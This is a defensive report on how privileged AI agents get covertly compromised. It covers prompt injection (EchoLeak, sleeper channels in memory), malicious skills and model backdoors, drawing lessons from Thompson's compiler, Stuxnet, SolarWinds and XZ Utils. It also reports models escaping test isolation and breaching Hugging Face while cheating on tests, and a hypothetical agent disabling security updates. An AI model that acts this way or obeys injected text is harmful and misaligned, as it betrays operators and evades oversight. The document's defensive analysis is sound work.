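# Securing AI Agents with Privileged Access against Covert Compromise

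## What does it mean for a privileged AI agent to be covertly compromised?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, chooses and carries out actions through tools, usually over many steps. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can file an expense claim, change code or pay an invoice, so it needs permission to use the systems that hold them. People often let it work with little supervision, because constant supervision would remove the benefit of delegating the work.

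An AI agent is covertly compromised when an adversary has gained hidden influence over it while it still appears to its operator to work normally. The adversary then doesn't need to break into the accounts system or the mail server, because the agent already has access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance issued in May 2026 by six cyber security agencies from five countries, likens such an agent to a malicious insider, able to copy out data or disable defences through its legitimate access "while appearing to function normally". Engineers were already losing files to over-trusted programs in the 1970s, but agents add a new problem because they take direction from ordinary language, much of it written by strangers.

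### The parts of an agent

An AI agent has five parts that matter for security. The model reads and produces text. Instructions, which the developer writes in advance, set out the job and its limits. Tools are services the model can call, such as a mailbox, a database or a command line. Memory holds notes and records that carry over between steps or days. Credentials are secrets, such as passwords, keys or tokens, that prove to a service who is calling and what the caller may do.

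Ordinary software, which engineers now call the harness, holds these parts together. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines it as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, keeps track of its state and produces effects outside itself. The model only proposes actions by emitting text, and the harness turns some of that text into effects such as a payment or a deleted file.

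Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a 2026 explainer, describes an agent's work as a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. In its example, an agent is asked to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photograph, picks out the amount and the vendor, categorises the expense and submits it through the company's system. The system flags a hotel charge above the nightly cap, and the agent asks permission to check the expense policy on the shared drive before it tries again. The table follows this task and adds a memory step at the end.

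| Step | Outside material that enters | Authority in use |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks the agent to submit the receipts | The request, plus any notes in memory from earlier trips | None yet |
| The agent reads the photographs | Whatever the hotel or taxi firm printed | Permission to open the user's files |
| The agent submits the claim | The expense tool's description of how to call it | The credential for the expense system |
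| The system flags the hotel charge | The error message | The same credential |
| The agent opens the expense policy, with the user's agreement | Text that any colleague with editing rights may have changed | Permission to read the shared drive |
| The agent corrects the claim and resubmits it | The system's reply | The credential for the expense system |
| The agent saves a note about the cap | Its own summary of the policy, which comes back in later tasks | Permission to write to memory |

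Almost every row brings in text that neither the user nor the agent's developer wrote. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the fact that the model receives data and instructions through the same channel. Because a sentence on a receipt and a sentence from the user both arrive as text, an attacker can write text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions, which is called prompt injection. The loop adds to the difficulty because each result becomes input to the next decision. A misleading line in the policy document can shape the final submission, even though the user only agreed to let the agent open the document.

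The expense system receives a valid credential and a well-formed claim, but the credential doesn't show whether the amount came from the receipt, the user or a sentence planted by a stranger.

### Privileged access and the confused deputy

Privileged access is permission to read, change or run things that an ordinary user of the system could not. A compromised agent that has it can do more harm than one that handles only a single employee's expense claims. Organisations often give agents more access than they intend. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the examples of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Both break the rule of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its current task requires.

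Excess access becomes dangerous when a program works for someone who lacks that access. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the classic account, a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the billing records. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the company's billing information.

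Hardy had trouble finding anyone to blame. The code that wrote the output was correct when its author wrote it, and became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra licence. To foresee the problem, the engineers would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. A list of forbidden names would not have helped much, since the directory held other sensitive files and some users had legitimate reasons to write there. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the user who ran it, and no way to specify which one applied to a given write. The compiler was a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that someone tricks into using its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks it.

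Tymshare first gave programs a way to switch between their two authorities. Some applications soon needed more than two, and by then the rules for opening a file had grown to fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that capabilities and conventional access control are fundamentally different. They also gave the first formal definition of freedom from confused-deputy attacks, for programs in a language-based setting.

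An agent fits Hardy's description closely, and in one respect it is more vulnerable than the compiler. The compiler served two parties and received the file name in a fixed slot. An agent serves its operator, its user and potentially the writer of anything it reads, and no fixed slot separates requests from facts. The problem Hardy described arises even without hostile content. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company devices for that purpose. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clear the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its own permissions allow both and no check compares them with the insider's permissions.

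### A minor tool in a procurement office

The agencies' procurement scenario, also invented, adds an adversary who acts through a component. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to the financial systems, email and contract repository, and it evaluates those permissions only once, at deployment. Over time, other agents start to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a tool in the agent's workflow that poses little risk by itself.

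The tool is useful to the attacker because it connects to the agent. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies explain that a tool with a two-way connection can send more or less arbitrary instructions back to the model, so whoever controls the tool can instruct the agent. The attacker uses carefully crafted requests to make the agent modify contracts and approve payments, which no normal user could do, without triggering an alert. The audit logs then show a trusted agent doing what looks like routine work. Each entry correctly identifies the agent but not the attacker it acted for, which delays detection.

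The attacker exploited the agent's trust in its tool and the financial systems' trust in the agent's identity. The permission review failed because it happened only once and the "low-risk" rating reflected what the tool could do alone, not what the agent connected to it could do. Restricting the agent's access to the current purchase would have limited the loss. Requiring human approval for each payment or contract change would have taken the decision away from the agent, provided the approver checked it against something other than the agent's own summary. Logs of which tools the agent used and what information it retrieved, which the agencies recommend, would have given an investigator initial evidence. None of these measures would have protected the tool itself. The agencies' general advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks would have ruled out the deployment.

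### Three routes to hidden influence

Hidden influence can reach an agent through a compromised tool, the content the agent reads, the software and suppliers it depends on, or behaviour already present in the model. These routes differ in what the adversary must control beforehand, and NIST's taxonomy provides terms for describing this.

An attacker who uses content needs what NIST calls resource control, the ability to modify a document, web page or other material that the model will read during a task. This is the easiest route, since anyone who can email a mailbox that an agent monitors can attempt it without an account on the target's systems. Such attackers range from petty fraudsters to intelligence services. The victim is often the agent's own user, who never sees the malicious text.

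The software supply chain consists of the packages, tools, build systems and suppliers used to make and update software. To attack an agent this way, an attacker must control something that the agent's owner chooses to install or has already installed. For agents this includes skills, which are downloadable bundles of instructions, often with code, that give an agent a new ability. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington policy institute, cites a February 2026 analysis by the security firm Koi.ai of ClawHub, an open marketplace for skills. Koi.ai found 824 malicious skills among roughly 10,700, or nearly 8 per cent. This figure does not measure how many people installed them. FDD also points to BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that Chinese state actors placed in widely used enterprise infrastructure, where it went undetected for a long period. BRICKSTORM is evidence of such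 actors' patience and skill, but not of an attack on agents, since it targeted conventional infrastructure.

A model backdoor is behaviour planted in a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that appears only when a particular condition is met. Planting one requires control over some of the training data or over the model itself. Anyone whose web pages a developer collects may control some of the data. A smaller group can control the model itself, namely publishers who offer doctored models for others to build on and, in principle, the developer's employees.

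These routes overlap. A skill comes from a supplier but contains text for the model to read, and a doctored model is itself a supplied component. NIST's taxonomy accordingly places poisoned data and poisoned models under supply-chain attacks. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) groups the threats differently. It classes prompt injection and data poisoning together as adversarial attacks, treats deliberate backdoors as a separate class, and leaves flaws common to all software out of scope. The division into content, suppliers and model is practical for a defender because each gives them something different to inspect: text that arrives during the work, an artefact with a publisher and a version number, or weights that nobody can simply read.

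However an attacker compromises the agent, the agent's access limits what they can gain. Security engineers group such gains under confidentiality (secrecy), integrity and availability. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners observe that agents are attractive targets for theft of secrets because they bring together users' requests, internal documents and the keys to connected services. An attack on integrity makes the agent work against its purpose and for the attacker's. The altered contract is an obvious example, but a summary that omits one inconvenient clause is harder to catch. An attack on availability denies other people timely use of a system, for instance by consuming its computing capacity. People notice outages, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has good reason to avoid causing them and to stick to quiet reading and small changes.

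### Actions that nobody ordered

An agent can also do damage that no adversary wanted. The agencies give the example of an agent tasked with maximizing a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. This may look much like an attack to the machine's owner, since in both cases an agent has used real access for a wrong purpose. US government bodies have begun to distinguish between the two.

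*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a NIST presentation from May, proposed one category for attacks on AI, including prompt injection, data poisoning and supply-chain compromise, and another for harm from an AI system's use or malfunction. The second category includes reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by means its designers did not intend. It also includes criminals deliberately using a model to help them commit crimes, so it is not limited to actions that nobody ordered.

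NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), written with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), distinguishes agents that act without instructions from those that follow an attacker's. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks. It defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has imposed. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it. According to a footnote, actions that result from an injected prompt or an intentionally backdoored model count as instructed, and the agencies do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. By this test, a covertly compromised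 agent is following an attacker's instructions.

In a contrasting case in July 2026, OpenAI models in internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this largely to agents trying to cheat on their tests, and describes dangerous actions "that no human directed". Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before OpenAI had traced the intrusion to its own models, reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and service credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models.

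One event can therefore be both a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, and a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target, in the terms used by NIST and its partners. Hugging Face had to remove the intruder whatever its motives were. The cause matters more to the agent's operator. After a compromise, the operator has to look for an adversary, a way in and other victims of the same document or package. After an uninstructed action, the operator has to examine the model's training and the task it was given. Least privilege limits the damage in both cases, and the October guidance recommends it for agents too. But when an odd payment first turns up under an agent's name, nobody can tell which kind of event it is. Finding out depends on having a record of what the agent had read, which tools it had called and which versions of the model and software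 it was running.

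## What do earlier cyber incidents teach about trusted software that turns hostile?

An investigator explaining an agent's odd payment needs accurate records, but whoever controls the software may also control the records. Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Four well-documented cases involve a compiler, a set of industrial controllers, a software update and a volunteer project. In each, the software kept doing its normal job while also serving somebody else.

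### Thompson's compiler

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into an executable, which a computer runs. An organisation that reads a program's source code before relying on it therefore also trusts the compiler to translate it faithfully. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed how someone could abuse that trust without leaving any trace in the source code.

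The attack works because a compiler can retain information that no longer appears in its source code. Thompson's harmless example is the symbol for a vertical tab in C, a language whose compiler is itself a C program. The existing compiler can't translate the symbol, so the programmer first writes its numeric code, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. The new compiler can translate the symbol, so the programmer can replace the number in the source with the symbol. The number 11 is then only in the executable, which copies it into every new version of the compiler it compiles.

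Thompson used the same property for sabotage. He added code to the compiler that recognised the Unix login program and mistranslated it, so that it accepted a password he knew as well as the user's own. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added more code that recognised the compiler itself and reinserted both additions whenever someone recompiled it. After compiling this version once, he could delete both additions from the source. The compiler's clean source still produced a corrupted compiler, which put the backdoor into the login program even though that program's source was clean too.

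Thompson concluded that no amount of source-level checking protects people from untrusted code. He added that he could have chosen another program that handles programs, or even processor microcode, where such changes are harder to detect. He credited the idea to an Air Force review of Multics, an early operating system, but couldn't recall the review's title. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, identifies it as a 1974 report by Paul Karger and Roger Schell.

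Accounts differ on whether anyone detected the demonstration. According to Wheeler, Thompson used it successfully against another group at Bell Labs, where he worked, and also corrupted the tool that engineers would have used to inspect the executable. Wheeler writes that nobody detected it and that Thompson said it never left Bell Labs. *Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes by thaliaarchi that draws on online discussions, reports instead that a colleague noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself. The notes are weaker evidence than Wheeler's dissertation, but the story is plausible because hidden code often has side effects that its author didn't plan.

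### Checking one compiler with another

For about 25 years defenders had no practical answer to Thompson. Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, builds on an idea that others had sketched on mailing lists. The defender starts with the suspect compiler's executable, its published source code and the source code of its "parent", the compiler that supposedly built it. The defender also needs an independent compiler. The procedure has three steps:

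1. Compile the parent's source code with the independent compiler. This produces a new parent that the suspect compiler has never touched.
2. Use the new parent to compile the suspect compiler's source code.
3. Compare the result with the suspect executable, bit by bit.

The defender compiles the parent compiler's source with an independent compiler, uses the resulting compiler to compile the suspect source, and checks whether the output is identical to the suspect executable.

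The comparison can work even though two compilers almost never produce identical files. Wheeler gives the example of a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two C compilers will translate it into different files, but both files will print 4. Similarly, the new parent differs internally from the original parent, but both do the same job of compiling, so their outputs should match exactly.

Wheeler proved this formally, under several assumptions. The defender must have good reason to believe that the independent compiler, the computer and the comparison tool contain nothing that would affect this test. The independent compiler must interpret the parent's source code as intended, including any non-standard features. The parent must also be deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input. Wheeler applied the method to four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler widely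 used in industry, and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

A match shows that the executable corresponds to its source code. Someone still has to read the source code, because malicious instructions in it would pass the test. But source code is far easier to read than executables, and an attacker now has to corrupt the independent compiler too. Other defenders can repeat the test with compilers they choose.

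Ordinary testing can't replace this check. As Wheeler points out, a corrupted login program makes the right decision for every password except one, so a tester who doesn't know that password will see a program that works. In *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, Coffee (2004) drew a different lesson from the lecture, arguing that organisations should treat important systems as fundamentally untrustworthy and put independent limits on what they can do. That approach doesn't require anyone to find the hidden code.

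### Stuxnet and the readings at Natanz

Stuxnet was malicious software that sabotaged Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. Kim Zetter's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (Zero Day, 2026) attributes it to the United States and Israel. Small dedicated computers called industrial controllers used valves and motors to regulate the centrifuges that enriched the plant's uranium gas. The operators trusted the readings that these controllers sent to their screens.

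*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two versions of the Stuxnet attack. The earlier one infected the controllers of the plant's protection system, which was meant to isolate failing centrifuges and relieve excess pressure. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop while it closed valves to raise the pressure. The recording went to the operators' screens, any automatic alarms, and the legitimate control program, which kept running but no longer controlled anything.

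The later version raised the speed of the centrifuge rotors from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for fifteen minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop before speeding them up again. Langner found that this version suspended the legitimate control program and did not use the replayed recording that popular accounts often attribute to it. With the program suspended, any screen that drew on the controller would have gone on showing the last normal speed. The attackers couldn't hide the sound of the rotors, however, and Langner thinks that staff could have heard the change if they had taken off their protective headsets in the centrifuge hall.

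Inspecting the controllers would not have helped much either. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) explains that Stuxnet hid its changes from anyone who looked for them through an infected engineering computer. Thompson had also hidden his changes, by corrupting the inspection tool.

The compromise lasted about three years. According to *Zero Day*, a Dutch mole installed Stuxnet in the autumn of 2007. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that someone submitted an early version to a public malware-scanning service that November, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus firm, reported a later version in June 2010, after it had spread beyond Natanz and crashed computers elsewhere.

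That version also carried valid digital signatures, which are cryptographic marks that identify the key used to sign a file and show that the file has not changed since. The attackers had compromised the signing certificates of two hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron, so that Windows would accept the attackers' software as legitimate drivers. Symantec dates the first signed driver to January 2010. Verisign, which had issued the certificates, revoked both that July.

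How much damage Stuxnet did is still uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* reports a major problem between November 2009 and late January 2010 that directly affected at least 11 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. Langner cautions that the 2009 problems could have had another cause, since nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected. Up to ten per cent of the centrifuges also broke each year in normal operation, so the operators had an innocent explanation for each failure.

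Microsoft repaired the Windows flaws that Stuxnet had exploited, but Langner thought much of the wider response was misdirected, because isolated networks, antivirus software and security patches would not have shown an operator that the pressure reading was false. The discovery of Stuxnet did further harm at Natanz. Zero Day reports that engineers there began to suspect sabotage whenever something went wrong.

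Checking a result on a second system helps only if the attacker hasn't compromised that system too. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes malware from 2005 that introduced small errors into high-precision calculations. According to Zero Day, Symantec later found that it targeted simulations of nuclear detonations. David Albright, a physicist quoted there, estimated that engineers would probably not have noticed values 1 to 5 per cent too low. SentinelOne observes that repeating a calculation on a separate system would have exposed the error. The malware therefore spread across the facility's network, so that an engineer who repeated the calculation on a nearby computer would get the same wrong answer.

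### SolarWinds and the signed update

SolarWinds sold Orion, a software suite for monitoring computer networks. Federal agencies also used it to manage network devices (Industrial Cyber, *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*). Orion therefore had broad standing access, meaning permissions that stay in force even when no current task needs them. Customers trusted its updates because they came from SolarWinds and carried the company's valid signature.

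Intruders inserted malicious code, later named SUNBURST, before SolarWinds signed the updates. SecurityWeek dates the malicious updates to between March and June 2020. The signature correctly showed that the file came from SolarWinds and that nobody had altered it in transit. Customers received the code by following the usual advice to install updates promptly.

Far more customers received SUNBURST, the malicious code hidden in SolarWinds' Orion software, than the attackers went on to exploit. SolarWinds told the US financial regulator in December 2020 that about 33,000 of its more than 300,000 customers used Orion, and that fewer than 18,000 might have installed an affected version (Krebs on Security, 2020). The company later estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST, and complained that news reports had used the 18,000 figure for victims of hacking.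 It based the estimate partly on records of the internet addresses that customers' computers had looked up, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* (2021). SolarWinds had an interest in a low number, but the US government's count, which SecurityWeek gives as roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies, is close to the company's estimate.

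On either count, the attackers pursued fewer than 1% of the customers who might have installed the code, largely because they chose to send further malware only to organisations they had singled out. The other customers still had to find out whether they were among the victims.

The operation went unnoticed for almost nine months, according to Reuters' *IT firm at centre of global hack says fewer than 18,000 customers compromised* (2020). NetSec.news recounts that FireEye, a cybersecurity firm, then discovered it while investigating a breach of its own systems. The discovery thus depended on the attackers targeting a company that investigates intrusions professionally.

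On 13 December 2020 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered users to disconnect Orion. This cut off the attackers' way in, but it also deprived organisations of a network monitoring tool just as they began looking for intruders. Three days later the White House brought in a group to coordinate the government's response, according to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* (2021) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) attributes the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

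Agencies already knew that suppliers were a risk. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2021) cites a 2020 report that found none of 23 agencies had fully adopted the recommended practices for reducing it. Limiting an Orion server to a short list of approved internet addresses would also have made it much less useful to the attackers, who had to reach the planted code over the internet before they could use it.

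### XZ Utils and the trusted maintainer

Volunteers maintain XZ Utils, a free data compression package whose library, liblzma, is included in many Linux systems. The account that added malicious code to the package in early 2024 had contributed for more than two years and had become a maintainer with authority to publish releases. The companies and volunteers who assemble Linux distributions relied on that record and had no practical way to check who was behind the account.

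Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed that logins over SSH, the standard way to reach a remote Linux machine, were using too much processor time. A tool that checks programs for memory errors was also reporting unexpected errors. His message disclosing the attack on 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), lists times for a failed login of about 0.8 seconds with the corrupted library and 0.3 seconds without it. Freund, who stressed that he was not a security researcher, first suspected a fault in one distribution's package and then traced the problem to XZ itself.

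The SSH server doesn't use liblzma directly. Several distributions had modified the server to report its status to systemd, which starts and supervises other programs, and a systemd library depends on liblzma. This put a compression library maintained by volunteers inside the program that decides who may log in to a machine. Freund hadn't finished analysing the code when he published, but he thought it was likely to give an attacker some form of access, or the ability to run commands, before the normal login check.

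The attacker had also split the code. Most of it sat in the project's public repository, disguised as test files. A part needed to activate it appeared only in the release archives, the packaged copies from which distributions build their software. Someone who read only the repository would have missed that part, but comparing the archives with the repository would have revealed it.

When the code caused errors in some systems, the next release tried to work around them, and the committer discussed the "fixes" on mailing lists. Freund therefore thought it unlikely that an outsider had merely hijacked the account. The affected releases had been public for about five weeks, and Linux distributions had adopted them mostly in pre-release versions. If the malicious code had been slightly more efficient, it might have reached far more systems before anyone looked.

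Distributions withdrew the affected versions, but the maintainer was also trusted outside XZ. Delalande (2024), replying to Freund on the same list that day, hoped that a recent set of Linux kernel changes involving the same person would get extra scrutiny. After a trusted contributor turns hostile, defenders have to review everything that person helped produce.

### Lessons for defenders

| Incident | Assumption that failed | Resulting control |
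|---|---|---|
| Thompson's compiler | Clean source code produces a clean program | Rebuild with an independent compiler and compare the results |
| Stuxnet | The control system reports the true state of the plant | Take readings from instruments that the control system cannot alter |
| SolarWinds | A signed update from a legitimate supplier is safe | Limit what the supplier's software can reach, and prepare to disconnect it |
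| XZ Utils | An established maintainer's release matches the public code | Compare releases with the repository, and investigate unexplained changes in performance |

Signatures remain useful because without them anyone could pose as SolarWinds or Realtek. But a signature only shows which key approved a file, not whether the key's holder was honest or whether someone had broken into the holder's systems. Tests can also miss malicious code if the attacker chooses the conditions under which it acts. Records of how suppliers build software and what it contains provide some further assurance, but SUNBURST entered through a genuine supplier's own build process.

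Chance also played a large part in the discoveries. Crashes outside Natanz exposed Stuxnet, one expert victim exposed SUNBURST, and a half-second delay exposed the XZ code. Attacks without a visible side effect are less likely to be found and recorded, so defenders need limits that work even while a compromise remains undiscovered.

### How far the analogy with agents holds

Like Orion, an AI agent often has standing access to many systems and receives a stream of updates from outside. A minor tool or skill in the agent can also resemble liblzma, because it can run inside a process with much greater authority. The analogy weakens when a defender tries to inspect the model.

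People can read the instructions in a program's source code, but a model's weights contain no line that corresponds to a rule such as "accept this password". *Beyond Trusting Trust* (McDanel, 2025) compares Thompson's compiler with language models that write code. An analyst can find malicious instructions in a compiled program because they follow a fixed logic, but McDanel judged direct inspection of a model's weights infeasible. Few reliable methods exist for detecting model backdoors, so the problem is practical as well as theoretical.

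Conventional security tools help with only part of a model. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), a model package can include code that runs when someone loads it, and ordinary scanning can look for that code. An adapter, a small add-on file that adjusts a model, can change the model's behaviour while the main weights stay the same, so a defender who verified only those weights would miss the change. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) distinguishes conventional supply-chain attacks, which add executable malware, from attacks that change how a model behaves. The second kind adds no malware for a scanner to detect.

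Wheeler's method doesn't transfer easily to AI models either. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and training program. Large training runs are hard to repeat exactly, so a mismatch between the original and retrained weights would prove little. A match would show only that the weights came from that data, which for a large model is far more text than any team could read.

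McDanel proposes a statistical check on code-writing models. Several independently trained models answer the same request, and each scores the others' answers by the average log-probability it assigns to their tokens (words or fragments of code). The system selects the answer with the highest average score from the other models. If one model inserts something malicious, the others should assign it a low probability.

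McDanel's scoring depends on the models not sharing the same hidden flaw, which may be a poor assumption if they learned from the same web pages. The malicious part must also be large relative to the whole answer, or the average will barely move. Wheeler's comparison has no such size requirement, because it fails if even one bit differs. The scoring would also tend to reject code that is unusual but correct. McDanel reports no experiment, so how often the scoring would catch a real attack is unknown.

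Language models also make mistakes, which can hide an attack much as frequent breakdowns did at Natanz. McDanel points out that a reviewer who finds a security hole in code written by a model may blame poor programming or a "hallucination", the usual term for something a model confidently makes up.

The larger difference is that an attacker may not need to change an agent's software. Thompson's compiler backdoor, Stuxnet, SUNBURST and the XZ backdoor all required altering a program. An agent with intact software and genuine weights is still open to prompt injection, for example through an email. Checking signatures, rebuilding the software and comparing it with a repository can't detect such an attack, because nothing they check has changed.

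Harm may also appear long after its cause. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes how a document found in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated task weeks later. Chu found no benchmark in the 116 papers surveyed that tests attacks that persist across sessions. Harm can also come from a combination of actions that the agent is allowed to take individually.

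Chu also argues that a control in one layer of an agent, such as its memory or its tools, cannot detect an attack confined to a different layer. This is a good reason not to rely on a single filter. Monitoring other layers can still be useful, because real attacks often affect more than the layer they are in. The XZ code was in a compression library, but Freund noticed its effects in a login service.

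Controls that don't require anyone to understand the model carry over best to AI agents. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends loading models in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and running them with least privilege. An agent that can't reach the payroll system can't copy its records, however an attacker gained influence over the agent. Coffee's reading of Thompson therefore applies to agents with little change.

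The lesson about independent observation also applies to AI agents, provided that the observation is independent. An agent's summary of its own work is like the pressure reading at Natanz, since it passes through the component that may be compromised. The bank's record of a payment is better evidence than the agent's own report. A second agent that runs on the same model and reads the same documents may repeat the first agent's error, just as the computers on fast16's network did.

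Revocation worked in the earlier cases once people knew what to revoke. Verisign cancelled two certificates, agencies disconnected Orion, and distributions returned to older versions of XZ. An operator can likewise cancel an agent's credentials and stop it from acting, which is easier if the agent has its own credentials rather than an employee's. The operator must then check the agent's memory, because a note planted there will remain after the agent gets new credentials. If the fault lies in the model, the operator also has to decide which earlier version is safe, and may have no way to tell.

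## How can the content an agent reads take it over, and can the model be taught to resist?

Prompt injection leaves an agent's software and weights untouched. It succeeds because of the way a language model takes in text.

### One stream of tokens

Before each step, the harness combines the developer's instructions, the user's request, notes from memory and the results of earlier tool calls into one long sequence. Software then converts the sequence into tokens, and the model uses all of them to predict the next one. Special tokens mark where the user's message ends and where a tool's result begins, but the model processes these markers as input too. Training makes the model likely to act on text marked as the user's message and to treat text marked as a tool result as information, but no separate program enforces the difference.

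Databases once had a similar weakness. Websites used to insert a visitor's text directly into a database command, so a visitor could type a command of their own. Engineers solved this by sending the command and the text separately, so the database never executes the text. A language model has no separate input for data, because the same network interprets documents and follows instructions.

Developers can't forbid agents to follow instructions in documents, because some tasks require it. For example, a user who asks an agent to install a program using its manual wants the agent to follow instructions that a stranger wrote. The agent has to judge whether each instruction serves the user's request, and it can't tell that from the text's position in its input alone.

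In direct prompt injection, the user writes the hostile instructions, usually to override the developer's rules. In indirect injection, the instructions arrive in a web page, document or tool result that the agent retrieves. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with formalising the distinction. Greshake and colleagues showed early on that indirect injection could compromise real applications built on language models.

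Indirect injection is also easy to hide from the user. In one scenario from a public attack competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks ordinary, so the user misses the deadline. The log of tool calls would show what happened, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that these logs are usually too long and complex for people to inspect.

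### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2025 Aim Labs, a security research group, disclosed EchoLeak, an indirect injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their mail and files. As Cross (2026) recounts in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, the flaw let an outsider extract an organisation's data without any user interaction. The outsider only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the email's instructions.

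The attack worked because Copilot placed a stranger's email in the same context as confidential files, and the application automatically loaded a link in Copilot's output. Loading the link sent the data out. Copilot had a filter for injected instructions, but the researchers got past it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The fix closed this route but didn't give the model a reliable way to tell instructions from data. Stricter control of outgoing connections would have limited the harm even if an attacker had hijacked the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry association of AI developers, describes one such control, which stops agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already publicly indexed, so an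 attacker can't send out stolen data by hiding it in a custom address.

### Instructions that outlast the task

An injected instruction usually loses its effect when the task ends and the harness clears the model's context, but memory can preserve it. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) examines agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, which run continuously under their owner's identity and combine messaging, memory, skills, a scheduler and a command line. The paper defines a "sleeper channel" as an injection that enters through one of these parts, persists in a memory, skill, scheduled job or file, and later takes effect through another part, even if the attacker is no longer present.

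In the main example, which is hypothetical, an email recommends a daily health check for the owner's computer and includes a web address that an attacker controls. The agent saves a summary of the email in its memory. Days later the owner asks the agent to set up the check, and the agent creates a scheduled job that contacts the attacker's address. This is Hardy's confused deputy again. The owner asked for the job but can't tell that a stranger supplied the address. The scheduler then runs the job without calling the model, so a more resistant model would no longer help.

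Maloyan and Namiot traced this route through OpenClaw's source code. OpenClaw surrounds outside content with markers and a security warning, but these reach only the model, and no later component checks where the content came from. OpenClaw also asks the owner to approve some commands, but it decides when to ask based on the tool the agent is trying to use, regardless of where the data came from. Maloyan and Namiot propose recording the source of every item and asking the owner to approve the exact action. Their work shows that the route exists, but they have not yet measured how often the attacks succeed on real models.

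Chu cites MINJA, a 2025 attack that used only ordinary queries to insert false entries into an agent's memory. The insertion succeeded 98.2% of the time, but an attacker also needs the agent to retrieve the entry later and act on it.

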